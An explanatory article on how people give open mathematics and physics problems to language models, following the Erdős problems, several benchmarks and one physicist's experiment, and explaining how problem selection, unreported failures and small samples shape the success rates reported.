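# Can language models solve open research problems found in the literature, and what do their success rates mean?

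## What the workflow is and what a success rate measures

An open problem is a stated research question with no complete answer in the literature. Research papers often contain such problems, and mathematicians have long collected them into lists. Since late 2025, a growing number of people, from professors to hobbyists, have given open problems to general-purpose large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and published the answers that pass checking. These efforts have settled forgotten puzzles and a few of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, with a little from theoretical physics, so it is a weak guide to fields where only an experiment can confirm an answer.

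### From a question to a reported result

The workflow has five steps. Someone finds a question marked as open, chooses it, prompts a model with it, checks the answer and reports the result. Each step relies on the one before, so a mistake at the start can go unnoticed until the end. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how this happened to two friends, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, at Christmas 2025. Barreto announced that a model had solved Problem 333 on erdosproblems.com, a website that collects the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper, so it should not have been marked as open.

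A question labeled "open" may already have been solved. Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, warns on its problem pages that "open" reflects his current belief and that a full or partial solution may exist in literature he doesn't know about.

Researchers choose either a single problem from a long list or a problem set, from which someone later computes a success rate. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes how one group chose problems from a well-known list of open questions in group theory for Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the startup Harmonic. One criterion was closeness to Lean's existing library of formalised mathematics, so that Aristotle needed less groundwork just to state a question. This is a sensible use of limited computing time, but it also raises the share of problems the system solves, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot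 tell by how much.

The prompting step consists of attempts. An attempt is one run of one model on one problem under a stated budget, which limits money, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and by which companies charge). The model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs it in a loop and enforces the limits. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems by Adamczewski and Bloom, allowed each attempt $300 and 72 hours. Its harness supplied a command line, algebra software and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, and blocked internet access.

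The harness a model runs in can affect whether it solves a problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a question about algebraic groups for which GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof through its ordinary web interface. GPT-5.5 produced a correct proof in 44 minutes inside Rethlas, a harness in which one agent writes a proof and another referees it. Liu works on such systems and picked the example, so it shows that the difference can be large, but not how large it usually is. Price does something similar by hand. He asks a chatbot for a solution, gives that solution to a fresh chat for criticism, and repeats until the argument looks workable.

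The wording of the prompt also matters. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. The Kourovka group likewise tried restating a problem so that Aristotle could not recognise it as open.

An attempt that appears to succeed produces a claimed solution, which is an answer that the model presents as complete but nobody has yet checked. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped to organise a February 2026 test of models on ten unpublished research questions, told Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that a model will offer a solution 90 percent of the time and will sound confident about it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged most of the purported proofs circulating at the time to be bogus.

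An expert can check a claimed solution by reading the argument, but this is slow and depends on finding a willing expert. Alternatively, the solver or the model can write the proof in the programming language Lean, so that a computer can check it line by line. A small trusted program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows, and a proof that passes is called a formal proof. Most work in Lean draws on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have formalised. Lean checks the proof against the statement as someone typed it in, so a person still has to judge whether that statement captures the original problem.

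The last step is reporting, which determines what other people learn about the attempts. The Kourovka group had Aristotle draft a plain-language version of each formal proof to share with the list's editors, the people who had proposed the problems, and reviewers. Researchers rarely write up and share failed attempts this way. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the result in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

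### Small questions and famous conjectures

Open problems differ greatly in importance and in how many people have tried to solve them. Generations of number theorists have tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, but most open questions in papers have received far less attention. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, who studies optimisation algorithms, spent several evenings on a question that the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov had raised in 1983: whether a popular method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles down or may swing around that point forever. Ryu prompted ChatGPT, discarded its errors and fed the correct fragments back. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had solved a simplified case, and a few days later he had a full proof that the method converges. "It's not the most important problem," Ryu told Quanta Magazine, "but I know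 10 people who would very much appreciate a solution." A question can stay open for decades partly because it is hard and partly because few people are working on it.

Erdős posed thousands of questions of both sorts in papers and letters before his death in 1996, often with a cash prize. Bloom began collecting them in early 2023, at first for his own use, and put a couple of hundred online. In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around it. By 17 October 2026 the list had grown to 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved and 645 unresolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a site that tracks the database. The database recorded a solution in Lean for 318 problems.

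Most attempts of this kind have used this list. It is free and all in one place, and its problems come mainly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. A success rate on Erdős problems therefore measures performance in areas of mathematics that favour language models.

A success rate is also an average over very unequal problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had spent on them. They add that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They name three exceptions, Problems 90, 146 and 183, which they describe as famous questions with a long record of partial results.

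The number of problems that move from "open" to "solved" can overstate how many new proofs AI has helped produce. About 100 Erdős problems were moved to "solved" with help from AI between October 2025 and February 2026, but Scientific American reports that most of the help was literature search, in which a model found a proof that was already published.

### Counting successes

A success rate is the number of problems correctly solved divided by the number attempted, with both numbers stated. The denominator has to include every problem attempted, including failures that nobody reported.

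The success rate applies to a particular combination of model, harness, budget and problem set, and changing any of them can change the count. In Adamczewski and Bloom's run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a valid disproof of Erdős Problem 1, a question from 1931. They left it out of the score because the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices, which was over the $300 limit. The rate also depends on how answers are checked. They accepted only formal proofs, so a model that found a correct argument but could not express it in Lean scored nothing for that problem.

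When counts are small, luck can strongly affect the measured success rate, and a confidence interval shows how much. Four of the five models in the same study solved 0 of 68 problems, but their true rates, meaning the rates they would show over a very long series of similar problems, may not be zero. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail each problem with probability 0.99, so it would fail all 68 with probability 0.99^68, or about 50%. The chance of a zero score falls to 13% at a true rate of 3%, to 3% at 5%, and to less than 0.1% at 10%.

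A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. Over many repetitions, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For 0 successes in 68 attempts, the interval runs from 0% to about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 2 in 68, a rate of 2.9%, with an interval from 0.4% to 10%. A hobbyist who solves one of five problems can report a rate of 20%, but with so few attempts the interval runs from 0.5% to 72%.

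The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but they are only roughly so. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which all sums of pairs are different), and a single new insight could conceivably settle all seven. The interval also doesn't cover other kinds of problems. Bloom picked the 68 as the hardest and most interesting that remained, so the success rate could be under 5% on them and much higher on the rest of his list.

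### What models have solved so far

The first wave of results came in the winter of 2025–26. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke describe a solution to Erdős Problem 848, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which the product of any two members, plus one, is divisible by a perfect square larger than one. GPT-5 supplied a key step, and mathematicians did the work before and after it, including contributing ideas in comments on Bloom's site.

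By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to Erdős Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Aristotle had turned it into a formal proof. The problem is about how large a + b − n can be when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. The proof shows that this gap can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, even when a and b both stay well below n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls the problem the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system," and notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Liu counts it among the open problems that are minor and relatively easy.

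On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only very slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with more such pairs by using algebraic number theory, which no one had successfully applied to the question. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. Quanta Magazine reports that one of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, wrote that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to it.

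On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that a map built from polynomials is reversible if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero constant everywhere. Liu describes the counterexample as an explicit map of degree 7 that satisfies this condition but sends different points to the same place. Other researchers verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean. The counterexample refutes the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

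Then on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis gives the best possible estimate of how many primes there are up to a given size. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that the code compiles, that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checkers accept it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

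None of these results comes with a success rate. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, which is very different from giving a model one question from a list. OpenAI's model for the unit distance problem was not available to the public. Companies have also released results in batches. Adamczewski and Bloom, who call such results "a numerator without a denominator," complain that the announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing cost and the extent of human help.

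A list of solved problems can suggest a much higher success rate than a model achieves in a controlled test. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark. The best model in the original controlled run had solved two, with one attempt and a $300 budget per problem. Language models can solve some open problems, including a few that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but working out how often they succeed, on which problems and at what cost requires knowing about their failures too.

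## One informal experiment followed from start to finish

Most people who give open problems to language models publish only what worked. In *Can AI answer open questions in physics?* (2026), Maciej Malinowski, who works at the quantum-computing company IonQ, published counts for almost every stage of his attempt, including those that went badly. He ran the experiment informally for his blog in the weeks before 5 June 2026.

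Malinowski wanted questions whose answers nobody knew. Benchmarks of research-level physics, such as CritPt and TPBench, use questions that someone has already answered, and the answers can leak onto the internet. New papers often mention questions that their authors couldn't answer or chose not to pursue. He guessed that many of these were fairly easy, because only a handful of people had thought about them.

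### From 275 papers to 48 questions

Malinowski collected one week of preprints, 275 papers in all, from the quantum physics section of arXiv, where physicists post papers before peer review. A text search for phrases such as "open", "unresolved" and "future work" found more than 200 candidate questions.

Most of them were unsuitable for a language model. Some needed an experiment, such as showing that a device works a few degrees above absolute zero. Others were loose plans for later work, or engineering tasks such as writing a complete compiler for distributed quantum computers. Some were very broad, such as how isolated systems of many particles behave out of equilibrium. He also set aside questions that he judged too big, including whether certain error-correcting codes in four and five dimensions protect themselves against heat.

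He and his AI agents then picked the questions best suited to a model, with the agents doing part of the work and some of it resting on his own judgement. They favoured mathematical claims with a yes-or-no answer, questions about a formula or a number, optimisation problems, and requests to extend a known result, for example from one qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) to several. This left 48 questions (less than a quarter of the candidates) from 33 papers (12% of the papers).

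The filtering came before any attempt to solve the questions, so it couldn't remove failures from the results. But the results cover only short mathematical questions that looked promising for a model, and most of the questions that physicists leave open in their papers are of other kinds.

### Switching models

Malinowski first set up an automatic loop in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote solutions and GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, reviewed them. He reports only that the loop's success rate was very low. He then switched to GPT-5.5 Pro as the solver and got much better results. He had no API access to that model, so he used it manually through its web page, and he says the rest of the experiment was less systematic.

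The switch from an automatic loop to manual work changed more than the solver, so this isn't a comparison of the two models alone. The post also gives no count for the first setup and doesn't explain what counted as a success before any author had replied. A strict reviewing model could have produced a low rate by rejecting more of the solver's answers.

The switch also affects the final numbers, because they come from the better of two setups. Malinowski's choice is sensible for someone who wants answers, but a person who picked a model in advance might do worse.

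GPT-5.5 Pro produced claimed solutions to 42 of the 48 questions, or 88%, close to Lauren Williams's figure of 90% for how often a model offers a solution. These came from 30 papers. Malinowski emailed each paper's authors to ask them to check the results. He received 16 replies and scored four as bad, nine as mixed and three as good.

### Two misread questions

Both bad results that Malinowski describes came from misreading the question. One question, from a paper on quantum measurements as a source of random numbers, was how much randomness a given "extremal" measurement can generate. An extremal measurement is one that nobody can imitate by choosing at random among other measurements. The model turned the question into an optimisation problem and presented that as the answer. But the paper already contained the same optimisation problem in slightly different notation, and the question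 called for an explicit solution to it.

The other misreading concerned a remark that asked whether the quantum version of conditional independence obeys a set of rules called the graphoid properties. Two things are conditionally independent when, once a third is known, one gives no further information about the other. The model found a counterexample by allowing any quantum state, but the sentence before the question had limited the discussion to strictly positive states, in which no outcome has zero probability.

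An example from ordinary probability shows why that restriction matters. Under one of the graphoid rules, if learning X adds nothing about Y once you know Z, and nothing about Z once you know Y, then X carries no information about Y and Z together. Let X, Y and Z all be the result of the same coin toss. Once you know Z, you already know Y, so X adds nothing, and the same holds with Y and Z swapped. But X alone determines both Y and Z. The rule fails because some combinations, such as two heads and a tail, have zero probability. Without the restriction, counterexamples are easy to find, but they don't answer the paper's question.

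Malinowski thinks a human reader would have understood the first question, and that the model would have interpreted the second correctly if it had looked up the 2008 paper cited in the remark. He may have contributed to the misunderstandings by presenting each question on its own, which makes it easier to lose the surrounding text.

### Partial answers

In the nine mixed results, the most common objection from authors was that the model's purported proof had too little detail to check. Malinowski blames his own prompts and says he got much better results once he always asked for detailed steps. In other cases an author found a step that didn't follow, or an assumption that differed slightly from the paper's. The model's reply was then that it could prove the step only under extra assumptions, and someone still had to judge whether the weaker result was interesting.

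One case shows how differently an author and a language model can interpret a question. The paper studied the Holstein model, which describes electrons that move along a chain and interact with its vibrations. It proved that, apart from trivial exceptions, the Holstein model has no local conserved quantities, which are quantities built from neighbouring sites that stay constant over time. It also suggested extending the method to other systems as future work. GPT-5.5 Pro applied the method to a whole family of similar chains and reported success. The authors replied, in effect, that of course the method works on similar systems, and that the interesting part would be to learn something new about them. Malinowski still gave GPT-5.5 Pro partial credit, because a less expert reader might not have seen that the extension was routine.

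Another paper left open whether a certain sequence of measurements is possible. The model proved that it is mathematically possible, but the author wanted to know whether anyone could carry it out in a laboratory. A third author had solved a problem for one qubit and mentioned several qubits as future work. He said he had never really meant to tackle the larger problem, but after seeing the model's first steps, he thought he might.

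Malinowski turned the authors' objections into scores himself, so the line between "mixed" and "bad" was partly his own choice. A stricter scorer could have counted the Holstein result as a failure.

### Three confirmed answers

The clearest success is also the easiest to follow. *One pure steered state implies Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen steering* (Song and Bae, 2026) is about two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold one of a pair of entangled qubits. When Alice measures her qubit, the state of Bob's qubit changes in a way that depends on which measurement she made and its result. If she can leave Bob's qubit in a pure state, one that is known as completely as quantum theory allows, that state is called a pure steered state. A given pair can have only zero, one, two or infinitely many such states.

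The open question was whether every entangled two-qubit state with exactly two pure steered states has rank 2. A two-qubit state is a 4×4 matrix, and its rank is 4 minus the dimension of its kernel, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. GPT-5.5 Pro answered yes, with what Malinowski calls a kernel-dimension proof, and the paper's authors confirmed it.

Malinowski doesn't reproduce the proof, but a relation in the supplement to Song and Bae's paper, dated October 2026, shows how short such a proof can be. Each pure steered state gives one vector in the kernel, and two different states give independent vectors, so the kernel has at least two dimensions and the rank is at most 2. If the rank were 1, the pair as a whole would be in a pure state, and an entangled pair in a pure state has infinitely many pure steered states. So the rank is exactly 2. The question was open and the answer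 is correct, but a specialist who worked on it would probably have found the argument.

The second success was a counterexample. *An Exponential Sample-Complexity Advantage for Coherent Quantum Inference* describes a procedure for turning some copies of a quantum state into a larger number of approximate copies, and leaves open whether the procedure is the best possible. The procedure adds extra quantum systems and later discards them. The model showed that in one small case, a method that works only on the original systems can do better. The authors accepted the counterexample but called it a small win, because they didn't know whether it was important or whether a revised conjecture would still hold.

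The third paper was *The relative entropy of magic and its nonadditivity* (Deckers, Neumann and colleagues, 2026). "Magic" is the physicists' name for a resource that quantum computers need to do things that ordinary computers can't simulate efficiently. One way to measure a state's magic is by its distance from the nearest state without any. Deckers and colleagues proved that the magic of several separate qubits is not the sum of their individual amounts in almost all of the cases that earlier work had left unsettled.

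The authors still had no proof for one case, although a numerical search suggested the same answer. They also asked whether states with a particular symmetry relative to their nearest magic-free state tend to have more magic. According to Malinowski, the model dealt with both points, and the authors planned to include the results in a revision. That plan is better evidence of value than a polite email, because the authors would be putting their names to the results.

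### What rate the replies support

Malinowski reports a hit rate of about 20%, based on 3 good verdicts in 16 replies (19%). The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 43% by the Wilson method, which is commonly used for small counts. A more cautious method, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, gives 4% to 46%. By either method, the true rate could be less than half the reported rate or more than twice as high.

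These intervals account only for random error from the small sample. They are valid only if the 16 papers whose authors replied are representative of all the papers attempted, and there is no way to confirm that. Authors may have ignored obviously wrong solutions, and they may have put off replying to the most serious ones, which take the longest to check.

We can avoid that assumption by calculating the lowest and highest possible success rates. Malinowski attempted questions from 33 papers. Three produced no claimed solution, so they count as failures. Fourteen produced a claimed solution that no author assessed. If all 14 were wrong, the model succeeded on 3 of the 33 papers. If all 14 were right, it succeeded on 17.

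| Assumption about the 14 unanswered papers | Successes | Success rate per paper |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 3 of 33 | 9% |
| Right as often as the answered ones | about 5.6 of 33 | 17% |
| All right | 17 of 33 | 52% |

The same calculation works for any experiment in which some answers were never checked. The lowest possible success rate is the number of confirmed successes divided by the number of attempts. The highest possible rate also counts every unchecked answer as a success. The gap between them is the share of attempts left unchecked, here 14 of 33, or 42 percentage points.

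If Malinowski had collected ten weeks of papers and the same share of authors had replied, the confidence interval would have been much narrower, but this gap would still be 42 points. Seven more replies from the original authors would have halved it. Anyone planning a similar test would therefore gain more from chasing missing replies than from adding papers.

The two kinds of uncertainty also add up. The cautious 95% interval for 3 of 33 starts at about 2%, and the one for 17 of 33 ends at about 69%. Without assumptions about the missing replies, the experiment is consistent with any true rate between those two figures for papers of this kind.

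All of these figures count mixed results as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the success rate to 12 of 16 replies (75%), and to between 36% and 79% of the papers attempted. The strict count is better for a headline rate, but the results depend heavily on nine verdicts that were hard to score.

### Papers and questions are different units

The model attempted 48 questions and claimed to have solved 42. Malinowski sent one email per paper and gave one verdict per reply, so the final count of 3 is a number of papers and can't be divided by 48 to get a success rate.

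The success rate per paper can't be converted into a rate per question from the published counts. Each of the 30 papers had at least one claimed solution, but the counts don't show which papers had the 12 extra claims. Suppose that a good verdict means every claim from that paper was right. If none of the extra claims belonged to the three good papers, the authors confirmed 3 solutions, or 6% of the 48 questions. If all 12 did, they confirmed 15, or 31%. Neither figure accounts for the papers whose authors never replied.

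Mixed verdicts cause the same problem, since a single verdict could cover both a correct and a wrong answer from the same paper. The experiment therefore supports a range for the success rate per paper, but no rate per question. A separate verdict on each of the 48 questions would have fixed this with little extra work.

### The checklist for a second version

Malinowski called the experiment "a win for the AI physicist" because his goal had been to answer one open question. By that standard he was right, since researchers confirmed answers to questions they had raised in three papers. He also concluded that stating an open question clearly is often half the work. Many of the questions in his collection were more like notes physicists write to themselves, or the closing remarks expected in journal articles, and the people who wrote them never imagined that anyone would take them literally.

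He wrote an eleven-point checklist for the next attempt, most of it addressing failures in the first. The model must quote the exact question and interpret it in context, which it failed to do for conditional independence. It must search the paper for places where the authors have already dealt with the question, and it may not present a reformulation as a solution. It had made both mistakes in the randomness case. Because authors found gaps in the first attempt, the model must write out every hard step or mark it as unproven. It must also report separately whether a result is correct and whether it is new or routine, which would have helped with the Holstein model.

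The model must also supply code for any computed result, test its solution on small and known cases, and make sure its definitions match the paper's. It may use the word "solved" only if every check passes. Otherwise it must call the result partial, proposed, plausible or off-target and state what is missing.

The checklist should reduce false claims, but it could also raise the reported success rate without the model solving any more problems. Suppose it had led the model to withdraw the four bad solutions before Malinowski sent his emails. He would then have had 3 good verdicts in 12 replies, or 25% instead of 19%. The success rate across all 33 papers attempted would be at least 9% either way.

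Some weaknesses of the design remain even with the checklist. Malinowski reports one result per question from GPT-5.5 Pro, so nobody can tell how much of the outcome was luck. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Repeated attempts would show which of the failed problems the model can sometimes solve. A fair comparison between models would need the same questions, instructions and budget for each.

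The papers' authors were also the only judges. They know their own questions best and can say what they meant, which a proof checker can't do. But they had no set standard or second reader, and several couldn't decide whether a proof was complete. Malinowski considered having the model write its proofs in Lean, which would have settled some of these doubts, but rejected the idea as overkill for physics.

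In his next post, *AI for peer review, ft. Claude Fable*, he had models check his own published papers line by line, which suggests an easier way to screen claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found two mistakes in an error-bar formula that no reviewer or co-author had noticed. The mistakes mostly cancelled out, but they still left the stated uncertainty about 30% too small. A similar check might have caught some of the gaps in the 42 claimed solutions before any author saw them. It would not have been enough alone, because on a harder paper Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at first failed to reproduce two of his graphs, and he had to suggest the cause of one failure himself.

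Malinowski invited collaborators for a larger test and warned that there might be little time to run it. The experiment needs questions that nobody has yet tried on a strong model, and he believed most physicists were not yet using such models this way. Some already used AI in related ways. *An Exponential Sample-Complexity Advantage for Coherent Quantum Inference* (2026), the source of one of the three good results, states that generative AI helped prove some of its lemmas and theorems, though not the main result.

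His blog's feed, last updated on 12 June 2026, contains no second version, and conditions have since changed. Scientific American reports that two groups of researchers submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, and both credited the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Members of both groups had heard the question posed at the Simons Institute earlier that month. If researchers now routinely try a model on a question before they publish it as open, the open questions left in new papers will be harder on average, and a repeat of the experiment could produce a lower success rate even with a better model.

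## How problems are found and chosen

Malinowski found his questions with a text search over one week of papers and sorted them partly by hand. Other groups have automated the search and built lists of thousands of open problems. Most people attempt only part of such a list, partly because someone has to check the answers. How they choose that part largely determines the success rate they measure.

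### Extracting conjectures from new papers

A conjecture is a statement that a mathematician believes to be true but can't prove. Authors usually put conjectures in labeled blocks, so a program can find them more easily than passing remarks about future work. OpenConjecture, a public collection of conjectures, relies on these labels. Its first release, on 17 March 2026, contained 890 conjectures from about six weeks of mathematics papers on arXiv, and its team adds new ones every week.

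According to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the collection starts with a program that downloads new papers and extracts their conjecture blocks. Many of these aren't open problems, because papers also state conjectures that they later prove or mention only as background. GPT-5 Mini, a small and cheap model, therefore checks whether each block is posed as an open question, using the 20 lines before and after it as context. For a study based on the collection as it stood on 21 June, the team also dropped papers outside mathematics and repeated the check with a stronger model, GPT-5.4.

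| Step | Conjectures left |
|---|---|
| Blocks extracted from papers | 3,738 |
| Labeled open by GPT-5 Mini | 3,030 |
| From papers whose main subject is mathematics | 2,261 |
| Still labeled open by GPT-5.4 | 1,924 |

GPT-5.4 rechecked conjectures that GPT-5 Mini had accepted and rejected 337 of them, or 15%. The team added this second check because arXivMath's own review of 20 questions from its similar collection had found that earlier work might already answer 30% of them.

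A search for labelled conjectures favours some fields. Most of the 1,924 conjectures come from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry, yet differential equations, optimisation, numerical analysis and probability each produce more papers than number theory or algebraic geometry. Researchers in those four fields presumably leave just as many questions open but label fewer of them as conjectures.

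In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for open problems in any form, including in older documents, to build a training set for language models. They gathered 1,233 documents, including arXiv papers whose titles or abstracts mention "open problems" or "unsolved", web pages found through Google, and problem sheets from workshops and conferences. GPT-5.5 read each document in full, copied every open problem word for word and drafted a restatement of each. This produced 20,835 problems, with a median of 10 per document and a maximum of 358. Claude Opus 4.7 then reread each source, added missing definitions and assumptions, and searched up to ten later papers for a solution.

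The rewriting addresses a weakness in Malinowski's experiment, in which the model misread questions he presented without their surrounding text. It lengthened the average statement from 290 to 1,192 characters. GPT-5.5 rated 94% of a sample of 500 as understandable on their own, up from 67% before the rewriting. Jenne and colleagues had less success with the same task. They revised their instructions and tried stronger models, but a reviewing model still often flagged the extracted context as incomplete. Some assumptions appear only in a paper's introduction, and specialists may leave others out because everyone in their subfield knows them.

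Finally, Son and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which they identified with a numerical measure of how similar two statements are. This cut about a third of the original entries and left 14,056 problems. Of these, 8,313 (59%) are labeled open, 18% unknown, 15% partly solved and 8% solved.

### Merging existing lists

A quicker way to get a large collection is to combine existing lists. Bespoke Labs built *ConjectureBench* this way in a two-day sprint shortly after the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It contains 14,865 open mathematics problems, each with a link to its source. Even 48 hours of continuous work would allow less than 12 seconds per problem, so anyone who picks one should read the original before trying a model on it. Bespoke Labs asks visitors to submit claimed solutions, along with the people and models involved, but it doesn't ask for failed attempts, so nobody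 can calculate a success rate from the submissions.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) documents the source of each problem more carefully. Its corpus has 12,151 records from 62 collections, and each record keeps the problem's original wording, its source and a dated status. Mathematics accounts for 93% of the records. Physics has 339, computer science 285 and machine learning 70, and no other field has more than 36. The corpus is therefore a poor starting point for studying how models do on open problems outside mathematics.

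Only 51% of the records in the corpus have the status "open", and another 46% are "unassessed". "Unassessed" means that the source doesn't claim the problem is still open, as with old workshop lists that nobody has updated. Even "open" means only that the source described the problem as open on a certain date. Yao and colleagues didn't check the status of every record.

Discarding the unassessed records would also change the mix of problems. It would remove almost all of the 3,470 problems from workshops at the American Institute of Mathematics. About 95% of the records labeled open come from three sources: TheoremDB (a database of problems for machines to work on), a collection of conjectures from the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians, and Bloom's Erdős list. A success rate on the "open" records would therefore mostly reflect those three sources.

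The corpus also contains duplicates, because the team kept every source's version of a problem. A famous conjecture may appear in several lists, and if a model solved it, counting each version separately would record several successes. It would also overstate the number of independent problems, which would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Lists of formal statements are smaller, because someone has to write each problem in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open-source collection at Google DeepMind with 1,642 open conjectures, taken from Bloom's site, Wikipedia, recent papers, the Kourovka Notebook and other lists. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution. More than half of the statements in the collection, counting solved ones, are in number theory or combinatorics. Contributors try to include both the general form of each conjecture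 and the simplest version that is still open. The simplest version is useful to someone looking for a first step, but solving it is a smaller achievement than the conjecture's name suggests.

### How a filter changes the rate

Suppose a model can solve 40% of the easy problems on a list and 1% of the hard ones. Its success rate on any selection from that list is an average of the two rates, weighted by how much of the selection each group makes up:

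success rate = (share of easy problems × rate on easy problems) + (share of hard problems × rate on hard problems)

Suppose a model solves 40% of easy problems and 1% of hard ones. On a list of 200 easy problems and 800 hard ones, its expected success rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 1%, or 8.8%. Now suppose someone filters the list for problems that look solvable with reasonable effort, and the filter keeps 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, which is 160 of each. The expected rate on this selection is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 1%, or 20.5%.

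| Problems attempted | Easy | Hard | Expected solutions | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 200 | 800 | 88 | 8.8% |
| Kept by the filter | 160 | 160 | 66 | 20.5% |
| Rejected by the filter | 40 | 640 | 22 | 3.3% |

The model is the same in all three rows, so the filter alone makes the success rate six times as high on the problems it keeps as on those it rejects. The filter is useful to someone who wants solutions, because it yields three quarters of them for a third of the attempts. But the 20.5% success rate on the problems it keeps is higher than the rate on the whole list.

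The formula works for any number of groups whose shares add up to 100%. In practice, nobody knows the shares or the rates beforehand, and a problem's difficulty for a model may differ from its difficulty for a person.

One model's success rate differed widely between two benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol settled 43 of 100 conjectures about integer sequences. The conjectures came from a pool that Google's Gemini had picked partly as "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". The same model solved none of the 68 Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave it. Bloom had chosen these from 652 open problems, keeping only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

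The difference in success rates, 43% against zero, comes from the choice of problems. Both benchmarks accept only Lean proofs, and the conjectures about sequences had the higher rate despite a smaller budget of $200 each. The filters may not be the whole explanation, because the two problem sets also come from different sources.

Some benchmarks select problems whose solutions are easy to check, though the problems can still be hard to solve. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 questions from the literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics, and favoured those where a reader could check the decisive steps of a proposed solution. They include Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 14.0% on average according to four judge models, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7.0%. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes stricter criteria for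 FrontierMath: Open Problems. Working mathematicians proposed problems that had resisted serious attempts, and a computer must be able to verify the solutions.

### Trying the most tractable conjectures

The OpenConjecture team filtered for tractability when it released the collection in March. GPT-5 Mini scored every conjecture on how interesting it was and how likely it was to be solved in the near term. A high score on the second scale meant roughly that an expert might settle the conjecture in an afternoon, and a low score meant that it needed a fundamentally new idea. The team gave the 20 most tractable of the 890 conjectures to GPT-5.4, which produced purported resolutions of six, two by proof and four by counterexample.

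Nobody independently verified the six claims. The team had GPT-5.4 translate them into Lean, and four of the translations compiled, but the team weren't experts in the relevant fields and couldn't confirm that the Lean versions matched the original arguments. One failed translation seemed to reveal a mistake in the proof. The success rate could therefore be anything from 0 of 20 to 6 of 20. Allowing for the small sample, the trial is compatible with a true rate from 0% to 54%. This range applies only to conjectures that a model has ranked in the top 2% for tractability.

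In their later study, Jenne and colleagues dropped the filter. They drew 200 papers at random from those with at least one conjecture on the cleaned list, then one conjecture at random from each, so that a few papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures, its Pro version tried those left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. The models produced claimed resolutions for 125 of the 200 (63%), including 82 (41%) in the first round.

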